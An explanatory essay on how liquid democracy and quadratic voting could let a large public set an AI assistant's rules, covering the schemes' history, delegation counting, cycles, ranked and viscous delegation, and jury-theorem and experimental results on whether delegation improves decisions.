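# Liquid democracy and quadratic voting for setting AI values

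## Why a vote on AI behaviour might need delegation and intensity

Liquid democracy and quadratic voting are two alternatives to the ordinary ballot, in which each person casts one equal vote on each question. Liquid democracy, developed by political thinkers and programmers, lets people delegate their vote to someone they trust. Quadratic voting, developed by economists, lets people put more of their voting power into the questions they care about most. Both have since appeared in proposals for letting a large public decide how AI systems should behave.

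Suppose the developer of an AI assistant asks a million of its users three questions. How should the assistant answer when someone asks about a politician's views? When may it give medical advice? And when someone asks for a picture of "a CEO" or "a nurse" without further detail, who should the picture show? All three questions appear, in slightly different words, in OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), a call for experiments in setting such rules democratically.

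The rest of the case is invented. Eighty thousand people answer, including two thousand doctors, nurses or pharmacists. Another six thousand live with a chronic illness and ask the assistant about their medicines most days. On the medical question, the developer offers a strict rule that has the assistant send people to a doctor and a permissive rule that has it answer and give its sources. The strict rule wins by 42,000 votes to 38,000.

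That result doesn't show what the clinicians thought. They make up 2.5% of the voters, and a pharmacist who has spent years watching people misread labels had the same say as someone who answered in a hurry. It also doesn't show preference intensity, which is how much a person cares about an outcome, as distinct from which outcome they prefer. For most of the 42,000, the strict rule may have been a mild preference, but for a patient who checks drug interactions every evening, it removes the main reason to use the assistant.

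*Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2018) describes one person, one vote as a form of rationing. Everyone gets one unit of influence per question and can't trade it, even if a patient would gladly give up her say on pictures of CEOs for more say on medicine, and another user would gladly do the reverse. How such a trade would affect everyone else depends on the price of the extra votes, and most of the thinking behind quadratic voting has been about that price.

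The 920,000 people who did not answer do not necessarily make the result worse. If the people who abstain are those who know least, abstention already gives informed people more weight. *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) makes this point against advocates of delegation. But some of those who did not answer are patients who had no time that week, and the developer cannot tell them from people who did not care.

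### How each scheme tries to recover the loss

In liquid democracy, each person can vote directly or delegate their vote to any other voter, who can then delegate it again. Anyone can take back a vote they have delegated. The person who hands over the vote is the delegator, and the person who receives it is the delegate. A delegate's voting weight is the number of votes she casts, including her own. Votes passed along a chain of delegations need their own counting rules. Direct voting works the same way but without delegation, and in the invented case people could abstain under it.

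Quadratic voting gives each person voice credits, usually the same number for everyone, to use on votes across several questions. The credits are not money. The number of credits needed on a question is the square of the number of votes cast on it, so each further vote takes more credits than the last. A voter can concentrate her influence on one question, but she uses up her credits quickly by doing so.

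Under liquid democracy, some of the 920,000 might give their vote on the medical question to a pharmacist they know and their vote on political topics to someone else. Ford (2020) argues in *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* that people have limited time and attention, and that delegation lets direct democracy grow without requiring everyone to study every issue. Under quadratic voting, the patient could put most of her credits into the medical question and leave the question about pictures to others.

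Quadratic voting and liquid democracy collect different information about voters, so neither can replace the other. A pharmacist who puts many votes on a question shows that she cares about it, but she may still be wrong. When a user delegates his vote to her, he shows that he trusts her, but not how much the answer matters to him. The schemes can be combined. Ford treats both as ways to handle voting power like a liquid, which people can divide among options and direct towards other people.

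### Questions with a right answer and questions without one

The developer might also have two warning texts for medical answers and want the one that leads to fewer people taking a wrong dose. This is a common-interest question, because everybody wants fewer wrong doses. Voters may disagree about which text works better, but only because they know different things, and a trial could prove some of them wrong. How blunt the assistant should be is a value question, because two users may agree on every fact about how people react to blunt answers and still want different assistants.

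Grossi, Nitsche and Papasotiropoulos, in *Modeling Liquid Democracy*, make much the same distinction among the 38 papers they survey. They call a model "epistemic" if voters are trying to find the truth, and "preferential" if voters have their own preferences over outcomes or delegates. Research on whether delegation is a good idea leans towards the epistemic side. Mooers and colleagues observe that it has typically assumed two options, an unknown truth, and experts who know more about it than others do. This setup suits experimenters, who need a right answer to score the group, but a good score doesn't show how the group would decide how blunt an AI should be.

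A user should want whoever is most often right as his delegate on the warning texts, but on bluntness he should want someone who likes the same sort of assistant as he does. A delegate with a doctorate in linguistics is no use to him on bluntness if she likes much blunter assistants than he does.

Even on common-interest questions, the case for delegation is not obvious. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that if each voter is right more often than not, and their errors are independent, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Eighty thousand users who were each right 51% of the time would almost certainly pick the better warning, even with no pharmacist among them. Mooers and colleagues point out that delegation can do harm here, because each delegator's own information is left out of the count. But Condorcet's result depends on errors being independent.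 Users who have all read the same misleading headline make the same mistake, and adding more of them does not help.

Intensity, by contrast, matters on value questions, where a rule that ignores how much people care may override a few who will suffer from the result for the sake of many who will hardly notice it. On a common-interest question, strong feeling is not evidence that a voter is right. Someone might spend more credits because she is surer of her facts, but that helps only if the people who feel sure are also the ones who know.

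Questions about AI behaviour usually mix facts and values. When an assistant may give medical advice depends on how often its answers cause harm, which is a factual question, and on how much risk adults may choose to run, which is a question of values. A user who picks a delegate for their knowledge of pharmacology also lets that delegate decide the question of values, on which training in pharmacology gives no special standing.

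### People, credits and tokens

An ordinary ballot counts each person once. Liquid democracy also gives each person one vote, but delegates cast the votes of everyone who delegates to them, so two people who started equal may end up casting one vote and forty thousand. In quadratic voting, people exchange credits for votes, and two people with equal budgets may cast quite different numbers of votes depending on how widely they spread their credits. Under either scheme, people start equal only if each person has just one account.

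Much of the field data on delegation comes from decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online bodies that govern themselves by votes on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. DAOs usually weight votes by the tokens each member holds. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) describes how token holders jointly manage programs that run on the blockchain. Another program, the "governance contract", fixes how they take part and how much influence each has. Mooers and colleagues note that several DAOs that use liquid democracy control billions of dollars.

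People earn tokens by taking part, receive them in free promotional handouts, or get them as founders and investors. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) reports that DAOs typically distribute tokens to users in proportion to the money each has put in. Voting therefore resembles a shareholders' meeting more than a referendum, since a member with ten thousand tokens has ten thousand times the voting power of a member with one, even before any delegation.

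This makes it hard to apply DAO figures to a public of equal voters. *Slaying the Dragon* reports that users who each held more than 5% of the vote on a proposal controlled 76.2% of the voting power in decisions. That figure doesn't show how much of the concentration came from delegation and how much from wealth, though both probably contribute. The 2026 study of centralisation examined 48 DAOs on the Ethereum blockchain and concluded that delegation helps to concentrate power, as do the rules for registering tokens and for staking them (locking them up).

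Claims about participation need the same care. Hall's *What happens when anyone can be your representative?* summarises his research with Sho Miyazaki on 18 DAOs, which covered more than 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals between 2021 and 2023. Members had delegated only about 17% of voting power. Because voting power is counted in tokens, that 17% could belong to a small fraction of the members or to most of them. For a developer with 920,000 silent users, the more relevant finding is that addresses that had voted often were more likely to delegate. Delegation gave active voters another option but did little to bring in the rest. Hall advises the research team of the crypto investor that published his summary, though this finding does little to promote crypto.

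DAO records are still valuable because they show how people use delegation when real money is at stake, though not how they would use it if everyone started with one vote.

### Where the schemes came from

Behrens (2017), in *The Origins of Liquid Democracy*, traces the idea of passing votes on to Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician better known as Lewis Carroll. In 1884 Dodgson proposed letting parliamentary candidates transfer votes to one another, so that votes would not be wasted on candidates who had no chance or already had more than they needed. A vote became the "absolute property" of the candidate who received it. Voters gained no power to decide issues themselves, and Dodgson did not mention transferring a vote a second time.

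In 1967 the economist Gordon Tullock proposed that citizens either vote on bills themselves "by wire" or choose a representative, whose vote would be weighted by the number of people who had chosen him. Two years later James C. Miller imagined a computer console in every home, from which people would vote on the major issues and leave minor ones to a proxy they could withdraw from one hour to the next. Miller thought this would free representatives to follow their conscience, because one who changed his mind could look for new supporters who agreed with him.

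Around 1995, Rob Lanphier suggested separate "stewards" for separate subjects, such as defence or education. He also saw that an internet vote would have to verify that each person voted only once, and expected somebody to solve that problem soon. Behrens notes that it was still unsolved more than twenty years later. Bryan Ford's 2002 proposal completed the modern scheme by allowing delegates to pass the votes they held to other delegates.

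The history of the name is less clear. Grossi and colleagues trace its first use to a user called "Sayke", who described a system for recommending votes to programmers, and they date its present meaning to about 2009. That year Behrens, Nitsche and two colleagues began to build LiquidFeedback, software that implemented delegation. The German Pirate Party made the idea famous, but according to Behrens the party arguably never made lasting use of it.

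Quadratic voting grew out of the problem of finding out what shared goods, such as parks and libraries, are worth to people. Paul Samuelson argued in 1954 that people have a selfish reason to misstate this value, and many economists took this to mean that no method of asking could get honest answers. In *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*, Tideman and Plassmann (2016) trace the solution from William Vickrey's 1961 work on auctions through a series of later mechanisms. The common principle they find is that a process works efficiently when each person bears the cost that their choice imposes on others.

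Many of those mechanisms charged people money. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1980), in *A Mechanism for Selecting Public Goods When Preferences Must Be Elicited*, used "influence points" instead. An authority announces a tentative plan, and each citizen spends points to push the amount of each good up or down. The more points she has already put on one good, the less a further point moves it. When all the pushes cancel out, the plan stands. Hylland and Zeckhauser conceded that majority voting often gets honest answers, but it doesn't show how strongly anyone feels. Their authority could also hand out points unequally for ethical reasons, so the mathematics doesn't require equal voice credits.

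Their method suited questions of amount, such as how much to spend on a library. Lalley and Weyl adapted it to decisions between two options. Weyl and the legal scholar Eric Posner then argued for using it in politics and company governance, notably in their book *Radical Markets* (2018). However, Lalley and Weyl advised against high-stakes political use until it had been tried in smaller experiments.

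OpenAI's May 2023 call for grant applications linked both schemes to AI. The company offered ten grants of $100,000, and each team had to try its decision-making process on at least 500 people. OpenAI did not intend the results to be binding. A footnote lists liquid democracy among the possible ways to decide, along with majority voting, elected representatives and a random sample of the population. OpenAI also judged applications partly on whether small groups could influence matters of great concern to them, which is the problem quadratic voting addresses.

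OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), a summary of what the ten teams learned, includes an example of that problem. One team reports that every session had a few people who felt strongly that it was wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions, and that majority voting produced outcomes they strongly disagreed with. These objectors resemble the patient in the invented case. But the summary doesn't include a measure of how much the majority cared, so nobody can tell from it whether a vote that counted intensity would have gone the other way. Another team, Inclusive.AI, had participants spread voting tokens over many statements to record how strongly they felt.

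## How delegated votes are passed on and counted

Counting an ordinary ballot only takes addition. Under liquid democracy, the developer in the invented case would first have to work out where each delegated vote ends up. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Record what each person chose on the question: to vote, to delegate (and to whom), or to abstain.
2. Follow each delegation to the next person. If that person has also delegated, keep going until the trail reaches someone who voted, someone who abstained, or someone already on the trail.
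3. Give each person who voted a voting weight of one, plus one for every delegator whose trail ended with them.
4. Apply the voting rule, such as a simple majority, and count each ballot as many times as its voting weight.

Suppose ten users are choosing between the strict and the permissive rule on medical advice. A delegates to B, B delegates to C, and D also delegates to C. E and F delegate to each other. C and G vote for the permissive rule, while H, I and J vote for the strict one.

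C casts four votes: C's own and those of A, B and D. E delegates to F and F delegates back to E, so neither vote is counted unless the system has some fallback. The permissive rule wins by five votes to three. If nobody could delegate and the five delegators didn't vote, the strict rule would win by three to two. It would also win, by three to one, if the others delegated as before but C forgot to vote, because all four of the votes C holds would go uncast.

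Researchers model delegation as a directed graph, with voters as points and delegations as arrows. In *The Cost Perspective of Liquid Democracy*, Alouf-Heffetz, Janeczko and colleagues (2025) observe that when each voter has at most one outgoing arrow, every connected group of voters contains at most one cycle, and no arrow leads out of that cycle. A program that remembers where each chain of delegations ended needs to visit each voter only once, so a million users would pose no difficulty.

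Counting gets harder if voters can approve several possible delegates and the system chooses among them. Alouf-Heffetz and colleagues gave each voter a cost for voting and a cost for delegating, then looked for delegations that stay within a total budget and form only short chains. This problem is NP-complete even when each voter approves only two delegates, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

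### What a delegation covers and how long it lasts

In many academic models, someone who delegates takes no further part in that decision. In LiquidFeedback, however, a delegation applies only when the delegator doesn't vote. If B reads the proposal after all and votes for the strict rule, B's delegation to C no longer applies to that question. A's vote now stops at B, so B and C cast two votes each, and the strict rule wins by five to three.

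*Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* (Grossi and Nitsche, 2026) distinguishes this automatic suspension from recall, in which a delegator who has lost confidence in a delegate withdraws the delegation. LiquidFeedback suspends a delegation only for the activity the delegator takes part in, so she can join the discussion of an issue and still leave the vote to her delegate. Automatic suspension saves people the work of cancelling and renewing delegations. However, nobody can know a delegate's voting weight until voting closes, since a late ballot from B takes two votes away from C. The right to recall a delegation protects only people who monitor their delegate.

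LiquidFeedback lets users delegate their votes on everything, on one policy area, or on one issue. When these overlap, the most specific delegation applies. A user could make her brother her default delegate, give medical questions to a pharmacist, and give a single question about drug interactions to a fellow patient.

Broad delegations save the most effort, but they also cover questions that nobody has asked yet. Someone who chose her brother when all the questions were about tone may later find him voting for her on medicine. If he has a medical delegate of his own, her vote passes to that delegate, who may be someone she has never heard of. Issue-level delegations avoid this, but she has to choose a delegate for each issue, which is work that delegation was supposed to spare her.

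Grossi and colleagues found that overlapping scopes are used in practice but remain largely unstudied in theory. No model in their survey covers both how delegations change over time and who wins the vote.

The developer would also have to decide who can see the delegations. If they are public, anyone can check the count, and delegators who can also see the ballots know how their delegates used their votes. But an employer or a vote buyer can also check whom someone delegated to. Li and Pournaras (2026), in *Resilient Liquid Democracy*, add that people tend to follow the crowd towards delegates who already look popular. LiquidFeedback records votes under voters' names, and data protection advocates in the German Pirate Party objected to this. If delegations stay secret permanently, however, nobody can audit how the votes were passed on. Li and Pournaras propose hiding delegations only until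 the count.

### Why people might delegate in a circle

In the ten-voter example, E and F delegated to each other and lost their votes because delegating meant not voting. If their delegations were defaults, used only when the delegator doesn't vote, E would cast both votes if F forgot, and F would do the same for E. If both voted, neither delegation would have any effect. If neither voted, both votes would be lost, as they would be without delegation. Grossi and Nitsche report that people sometimes set up short cycles on purpose, in case they forget to vote.

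In *Cycles in Liquid Democracy*, Brill, Colley and colleagues (2026) used game theory to study whether self-interested voters would form such cycles. Each voter in their model has a position on a line from 0 to 1, which could stand for how cautious she wants an AI assistant to be. She also has a fixed probability of voting and a tolerance, which is the greatest distance from her own position at which she would still rather have someone cast her vote than have it go uncast. Her payoff is her tolerance minus her distance from whoever casts her vote, or zero if nobody on her delegation trail votes. She chooses her default delegate without knowing who will vote.

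In one example, everyone has a tolerance of 0.25. Three of the voters, X, Y and Z, stand at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and vote with probabilities of 80%, 30% and 20%. X delegates to Y, Y to Z, and Z back to X. If Z delegated to nobody, her expected gain would be 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05. Delegating to X raises it to about 0.089, because X usually votes when Z doesn't and X's position is within Z's tolerance. Z's vote then goes unused only when all three abstain, which happens about 11% of the time, compared with 80% if she delegated to nobody. None of the three can do better by changing only her own delegate, so the arrangement is a Nash equilibrium.

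The general result assumes that acceptance is mutual, so if X would accept Y as a delegate then Y would accept X, and that nobody is certain to vote or certain to stay away. Under these assumptions, each group of two or more voters linked by delegations contains exactly one cycle in every equilibrium.

A trail can't end with a voter who delegates to nobody. Someone delegates to her, so he must find her acceptable, and therefore she finds him acceptable too. Naming him as her default does her no harm when she votes, and when she doesn't, he may vote on her behalf. She would therefore name him, which closes a cycle. The group can't contain a second cycle because each voter has only one outgoing delegation.

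Brill and colleagues also randomly generated electorates of up to 200 voters without requiring mutual acceptance, and nearly every linked group still contained a cycle. The equilibria they reached gave voters about 98% or more of an upper limit on their total gain, compared with about 50% when nobody delegated.

A cycle is not always the best arrangement. Suppose a reliable voter in the middle has a delegator on each side of her. If she names the left-hand delegator as her default, her vote can still be used on the rare occasions when she is absent. But when she and the right-hand delegator are both absent, his vote can now go to the left-hand delegator, whom he would never have accepted. Brill and colleagues give a three-voter case of this kind in which voters do best overall if the middle one delegates to nobody.

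In the model, voters also care only about who casts their ballot, not who wins, and each person's turnout is independent. In practice, users who all stay away in the same holiday week can't cover for each other. For an AI developer, the argument for tolerating cycles is strongest if users vote on many questions over months or years. In a single poll where delegating means not voting, E and F lose their votes.

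### Back-up delegates and fallback ballots

A system can recover some of these votes by letting people rank multiple delegates. Google tried this in an internal experiment. A vote may then have several possible paths, so the system needs a rule for choosing among them.

*Incentivising Participation in Liquid Democracy with Breadth-First Delegation* (Kotsialou and Riley, 2018) compares two such rules on a small electorate. Voter P ranks Q first and R second as delegates, and Q ranks T first and S second. R votes yes, S votes no and T abstains.

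Depth-first delegation tries every trail through a voter's first choice before trying her second. P's vote goes to her first choice, Q, and ends with S because it cannot continue through T. Breadth-first delegation picks the shortest trail, so P's vote goes straight to R, her second choice. Kotsialou and Riley ask why S, whom P never named, should come ahead of R.

The difference matters more if T decides to delegate after all, ranking P first and R second:

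| | Depth-first | Breadth-first |
|---|---|---|
| T abstains | S casts 3 (S, P, Q), R casts 1 | S casts 2 (S, Q), R casts 2 (R, P) |
| T delegates | S casts 2 (S, T), R casts 3 (R, P, Q) | S casts 2 (S, Q), R casts 3 (R, P, T) |

Under the depth-first rule, T's vote travels through P and Q to S. But T's delegation also creates a trail from Q through T to R, which P's and Q's votes now follow. S gains one vote and loses two, so a 3–1 win for "no" becomes a 3–2 defeat. Breadth-first delegation prevents a voter from being harmed by gaining support in this way, which is Kotsialou and Riley's main argument for it.

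The breadth-first rule may choose a short trail that runs through people whom the voters ranked very low. Brill, Delemazure and colleagues (2021), in *Liquid Democracy with Ranked Delegations*, propose a rule called MinSum, which adds up the ranks along each trail and picks the trail with the lowest total. In one of their examples, the depth-first trail has six steps and ends with somebody's fourth choice, and the breadth-first trail has three steps and ends with a third choice. The MinSum trail has four steps and never goes below a second choice. The other rules they tested also traded off short trails against highly ranked delegates.

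A system can also choose everyone's delegations together to minimize the total of their ranks across the electorate. According to *Unravelling Expressive Delegations* (2023), this method also protects delegates from losing out when they receive a vote, if it breaks ties by a fixed ordering of the voters. Such an ordering treats voters unequally, which is hard to explain to those placed last.

Back-up delegates can break cycles as well, but somebody has to decide who switches to their back-up first, and most users would never hear of the procedure for this. Suppose E's back-up is G and F's is H. If E switches first, both votes go to G and the permissive rule wins by seven to three. If F switches first, both go to H and the vote is a five–five tie.

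Li and Pournaras add a fallback ballot, which a delegator fills in herself and which counts only if all her delegates fail. In simulations based on real voting data, they made popular delegates drop out. With public delegations and only one delegate per voter, up to 49% of votes were lost. With ranked delegates and fallback ballots, about 3% were still lost, probably because the delegates who dropped out didn't cast their own votes. Some of the improvement may come from hiding delegations until the count, since this spread the votes over more delegates.

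Fallback ballots burden the people delegation was meant to help. Someone who delegated because she hadn't studied the question must now answer it in case her delegations fail. Brill and colleagues left fallback ballots out of their work on ranked delegation because they considered this rather demanding. A developer could make the ballots optional, but users with no opinion would probably leave them blank.

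### Votes that shrink and ballots in pieces

In viscous democracy, which Paolo Boldi and colleagues introduced, a vote loses some of its weight each time it is delegated. The formula in *Optimizing Viscous Democracy* (2024) multiplies the vote's weight by a constant α, between 0 and 1, for each delegation, so a vote delegated twice counts as α². Setting α to 1 gives ordinary liquid democracy, while an α close to 0 leaves delegated votes with almost no weight.

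C's voting weight in the ten-voter example becomes 1 + 2α + α². C's own vote counts as 1, the votes from B and D count as α each because they are passed on once, and A's vote counts as α² because it is passed on twice. With α at 0.5, C casts 2.25 votes and the permissive rule still wins, by 3.25 to 3. If α is below about 0.41, the strict rule wins. Whoever sets α can therefore decide a close vote, even if no voter changes their mind or their delegate.

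The usual argument for viscosity is that trust weakens along a chain of delegations. *Liquid FM* (2015), a paper on recommending music through delegated votes, objects to treating A's trust in C as equally strong whether A chose C directly or reached C through a long chain of people. In the second case, A and C may never have met. Viscosity also means that the software does not have to forbid cycles when α is below 1, because a vote that keeps circulating shrinks towards zero.

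But viscosity breaks the rule that each person has one full vote. With α at 0.5, A has a quarter of a vote, but would have half a vote if they delegated directly to C. This favors people who already know whom to choose. A user who trusts a friend to find a good pharmacist loses voting weight through the extra step, even though a main purpose of chains is to help people find someone better informed.

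Grossi and Nitsche reach the same figures without reducing the weight of anyone's vote. They assume that delegations are defaults and that everyone votes half the time. When C votes, A's vote reaches C only if neither A nor B votes, which happens a quarter of the time, so C can again expect to cast 2.25 votes. Otherwise, A or B casts A's vote at full weight. If turnout is anywhere near this level, a standing system with default delegations already weakens long chains, and an additional penalty seems hard to justify.

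Voters can also delegate part of a ballot, and some models, such as the one in *Generalizing Liquid Democracy to multi-agent delegation* (2022), let them split one vote among several delegates. In Pairwise Liquid Democracy, which Markus Brill and Nimrod Talmon proposed in 2018, a voter can delegate each comparison between two options to a different person. Suppose the developer adds a middle rule on medical advice, and a user delegates the three comparisons to a doctor, a lawyer and a fellow patient. The doctor chooses strict over middle, the lawyer chooses middle over permissive, and the patient chooses permissive over strict. Each choice makes sense on its own, but no ranking fits all three, so the system has to overrule at least one of the delegates.

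The survey that Grossi and colleagues presented at the IJCAI-ECAI artificial intelligence conference in August 2026 covers all these variants, but most of the models in it are the subject of no more than two or three papers each. Its suggestions for further research include ballots on which voters set some limits themselves and delegate the choice within them. For medical advice, a user could decide how much risk she will accept and let a pharmacist judge which rule stays within that limit. This would draw on the pharmacist's knowledge while leaving the value judgment to her. The developer would have to write the question so that it separates the acceptable risk from the choice of rule, and whoever writes the question gains some power over the answer.

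## Whether delegation brings expertise into the decision

Condorcet's jury theorem shows why direct voting is hard to beat on a common-interest question. If an odd number of voters, n, are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability Σ C(n,k) pᵏ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The sum runs over every k greater than n/2, and C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick which k voters are right. If each voter is right two times in three, the majority is right 74% of the time with three voters, 88% with 11, and more than 99.9% with 101.

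Delegation can raise the average voter's chance of being right (p) by moving votes from people who know less to people who know more, but it lowers the number of people casting votes (n).

### One expert and ten other voters

*When is Liquid Democracy Possible?* (Chatterjee, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a star-shaped network. The voter at the centre is right 80% of the time, while the voters around her are each right two-thirds of the time and know only her.

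Suppose there are ten people around the expert. If all eleven vote directly, the majority is right about 89.6% of the time. If all ten delegate to her, she decides alone and the group is right 80% of the time. The cases in between follow from the same formula:

| Delegators | Expert's voting weight | Chance of the right decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 89.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 89.6% |
| 2 | 3 | 87.8% |
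| 3 | 4 | 84.7% |
| 4 | 5 | 81.6% |
| 5 or more | 6 or more | 80.0% |

The first delegation doesn't change the group's chance of being right. It changes the outcome only if the delegator would have voted against the expert and the other nine split five to four against her. Eight of those nine cancel out, leaving the expert against two ordinary voters. The expert's odds of being right are 4 to 1. Each ordinary voter's are 2 to 1, and two who agree have combined odds of 2 × 2, also 4 to 1, so the evidence is evenly balanced. A second delegation lets the expert overrule three ordinary voters, whose combined odds are 8 to 1, and the group does worse. With five delegators, she has a majority by herself.

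Delegation looks much better if the other voters know less. If the ten are each right only 55% of the time, direct voting gives the right answer 69.2% of the time, and delegating everything to the expert raises this to 80%. But that advantage depends on the group being small. About seventy independent voters who are each right 55% of the time would match the expert without her help, and a developer consulting the public would have far more than seventy.

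### Why no local rule is safe on every network

In 2018 Anson Kahng, Simon Mackenzie and Ariel Procaccia asked whether a sensible rule for delegating could avoid the star's problem. They studied local delegation mechanisms, under which voters can delegate only to people they know. Such a mechanism may use information about which of a voter's acquaintances are better informed, but not about the rest of the network. Its gain is the group's chance of deciding correctly under the mechanism minus its chance if everyone votes directly.

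Kahng and colleagues wanted a mechanism with two properties, which Chatterjee and colleagues define. A mechanism has "positive gain" if delegation noticeably helps some large groups, meaning that for some fixed γ greater than zero, at least one possible group of every sufficiently large size gains more than γ. It does "no harm" if any loss from delegation shrinks towards zero as groups grow, meaning that for any ε greater than zero, every sufficiently large group has a gain above −ε.

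Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia proved that no local mechanism has both properties on every network. Their proof relies on networks in which very few delegates end up holding the votes. In a star-shaped network, each person at the edge is connected only to the better-informed person at the center. Delegating to that person seems reasonable, but nobody at the edge can see that everyone else is about to do the same. As the star grows, direct voting becomes almost certain to give the right answer, while the expert is still right only 80% of the time, so the loss from delegating approaches 20 percentage points.

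This worst-case result rules out a local mechanism that is useful on some networks and safe on all of them, but a mechanism could still work well on the networks people actually form.

### Which groups can delegate safely

Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy*, defend delegation by requiring less of it. Six of the seven researchers had set out the argument in 2021. Chatterjee and colleagues summarise that earlier version as having three conditions: anyone may delegate to anyone, voters' competences are drawn at random from a probability distribution rather than chosen to make delegation fail, and no single voter receives too many votes. For some distributions and patterns of delegation, positive gain and do no harm then both hold probabilistically.

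Chatterjee and colleagues extend the positive results to networks in which people know only some of the others. Each voter who delegates picks at random from acquaintances who are better informed by at least a set margin. This can work when everyone knows everyone, when everyone has the same number of randomly chosen acquaintances, or when the number of acquaintances per person is capped. In all these networks, nobody is vastly better connected than the rest.

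They also give two conditions, either of which is enough to prevent harm on the networks they study. The first is a limit on the voting weight of any delegate. The second requires both that nobody is nearly always right or nearly always wrong and that the number of delegations stays somewhat below the square root of the number of voters. Chance alone moves the number of correct votes by roughly that square root, so a smaller number of transferred votes will rarely change the winner. For a million voters, the square root is 1,000. The developer in the invented case hopes to reach 920,000 silent users, so it would have to rely on limiting each delegate's weight.

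Chatterjee and colleagues look for gains from delegation in large electorates whose average competence is slightly below 50%. A large direct vote is already almost always right when the average is clearly above 50%, so delegation can't improve it much. When the average is slightly below 50%, a direct vote will usually be wrong, and moving enough votes to better-informed people can raise the average above 50%. This could happen with the two warning texts if the less effective one looks more alarming and most users assume that alarming warnings work. But the developer would need to know that its users were likely to be wrong, and in that case it would have little need for their vote.

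### When news arrives after people have delegated

The results so far assume that voters err independently. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, August 2026) studies what happens when a public event influences many voters at once. In its model, people first decide whether to delegate. Then a signal arrives, such as an audit or a misleading report, and the remaining voters cast their ballots. Each voter's competence depends on the signal, and once the signal is known, voters' errors are independent.

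Suppose a study of the two warning texts comes out after users have delegated, and the study is equally likely to be sound or flawed. Ordinary users ignore it and are right 60% of the time either way. Pharmacists read and believe it, so they are right 95% of the time if it is sound and 35% if it is flawed, an average of 65%.

If a large number of users vote directly, they are almost certain to choose the better text in both cases. If they all delegate to pharmacists because pharmacists are better on average, the group is almost certain to be right when the study is sound and wrong when it is flawed. Delegation raises the average competence behind each vote from 60% to 65%, but it lowers the group's chance of deciding correctly from nearly 100% to about 50%.

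Spreading the delegations over ten thousand pharmacists would not help, because the same flawed study would mislead them all. A limit on voting weight protects a group against one delegate's bad luck, but not against a mistake that all the delegates share.

Delegating to people with lower average competence can also improve the group's decisions. If users were the ones who believed the study, with competences of 90% and 45%, their average would be 67.5%. Pharmacists who were right 60% of the time in both cases would have a lower average, yet delegating to them would raise the group's chance of a right decision from about 50% to nearly 100%. Gilbert and colleagues prove that delegating by average competence can break the do-no-harm condition, and that a beneficial rule may send votes to people with a lower average.

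Three proposed mechanisms address cases where a new signal can change who is better informed. The most cautious lets people delegate only to an acquaintance who is better informed by a set margin under either signal. It keeps the guarantees of the simpler models, but few people can delegate if the signal often reverses who is better informed. A looser mechanism lets people delegate to someone who is better informed under one signal and not much worse under the other. This raises the expected number of correct votes, but the group still needs separate protection against concentrated voting weight. In the third mechanism, people exchange information along chains of acquaintances before delegating, so that every vote ends with someone who is better informed under both signals. This requires several rounds of communication and a limit on how many people could delegate to any one voter.

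All three mechanisms depend on labels that show each voter which acquaintances are better under each signal. Gilbert and colleagues assume that some reputation or certification system supplies these labels, and leave learning them to future work. This is a large assumption, since the most damaging signals may be ones that nobody expected. A simpler remedy is to cancel a delegation when the delegator votes, as LiquidFeedback does. Users who learn that the study is flawed could then vote for themselves, though this helps only those who are still following the issue.

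### A proof that some delegation always helps

The most general result in favour of delegation comes from economists who are sceptical of it. They reported their first findings in Campbell, Casella and colleagues (2022), *Liquid Democracy. Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting*. That paper became the one by Mooers and colleagues, last revised in June 2026.

In the model of Mooers and colleagues, a group chooses between two options, one of which is right. Everyone knows who the experts are and how often they are right. The other voters' information is somewhere between a coin toss and the experts' level in reliability, and each of these voters knows only how reliable their own is. If someone delegates, their vote goes to a randomly chosen expert.

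The theorem holds for any number of experts, two or more other voters, and any continuous distribution of reliability over that range. In every case, at least one equilibrium with some delegation makes the right decision strictly more likely than direct voting without abstention does.

The proof relies on everyone wanting the same outcome, so a voter who improves her own prospects by changing her choice also improves everyone else's. The best possible pattern of voting and delegating must therefore be an equilibrium, since otherwise someone could improve on it. Having everybody vote isn't an equilibrium, because a voter whose information is barely better than a coin toss would do better to delegate to an expert. So the best pattern includes some delegation and beats having everybody vote.

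The same argument fails for abstention when the number of voters is odd. Suppose everyone else votes, and one voter's information is no better than a coin toss. Her abstention matters only if the others tie, and then a coin toss decides. She loses nothing by voting, so everyone voting can be an equilibrium, and it may be the best one. Mooers and colleagues give an example with one expert and two other voters who are usually almost as reliable. In the only equilibrium with abstention, the other two always abstain and the expert decides alone, which is worse than a vote among all three.

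Depending on the group, the best equilibrium with delegation can be better or worse than the best equilibrium with abstention. In the numerical examples of Mooers and colleagues, either option typically improved the chance of a right decision by only 1–3%, unless the experts were far better informed than everyone else.

The theorem also requires that some voters could be about as accurate as a coin toss. Nobody in the eleven-voter star is that inaccurate, which is why no amount of delegation helps there. With an odd number of voters and a single expert who is right 70% of the time, delegation can't improve on direct voting if everyone else is right more than about 60.4% of the time. In a real public, some people will know almost nothing about drug warnings, but the benefit the theorem describes depends on whether they are the ones who delegate.

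### What people did in the laboratory

Mooers and colleagues tested this with 300 participants, mainly undergraduates at Columbia University and Barnard College, who took part over Zoom. In each round a computer placed a prize in a green or a purple box and sent every participant a message naming a colour, along with the probability that the message was accurate. That probability was 70% for experts and a random figure between 50% and 70% for everyone else. Experts had to vote, while non-experts could vote or delegate in some rounds and vote or abstain in the rest.

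The groups had either five members, including one expert, or fifteen members, including three. The theory gives these predictions for the equilibria in which delegation and abstention help:

| | Groups of 5 | Groups of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts should delegate if their accuracy is below | 54.3% | 53.2% |
| Predicted share of non-experts delegating | 21.5% | 16.2% |
| Right decisions with delegation | 73.1% | 84.3% |
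| Right decisions with abstention | 72.4% | 84.9% |
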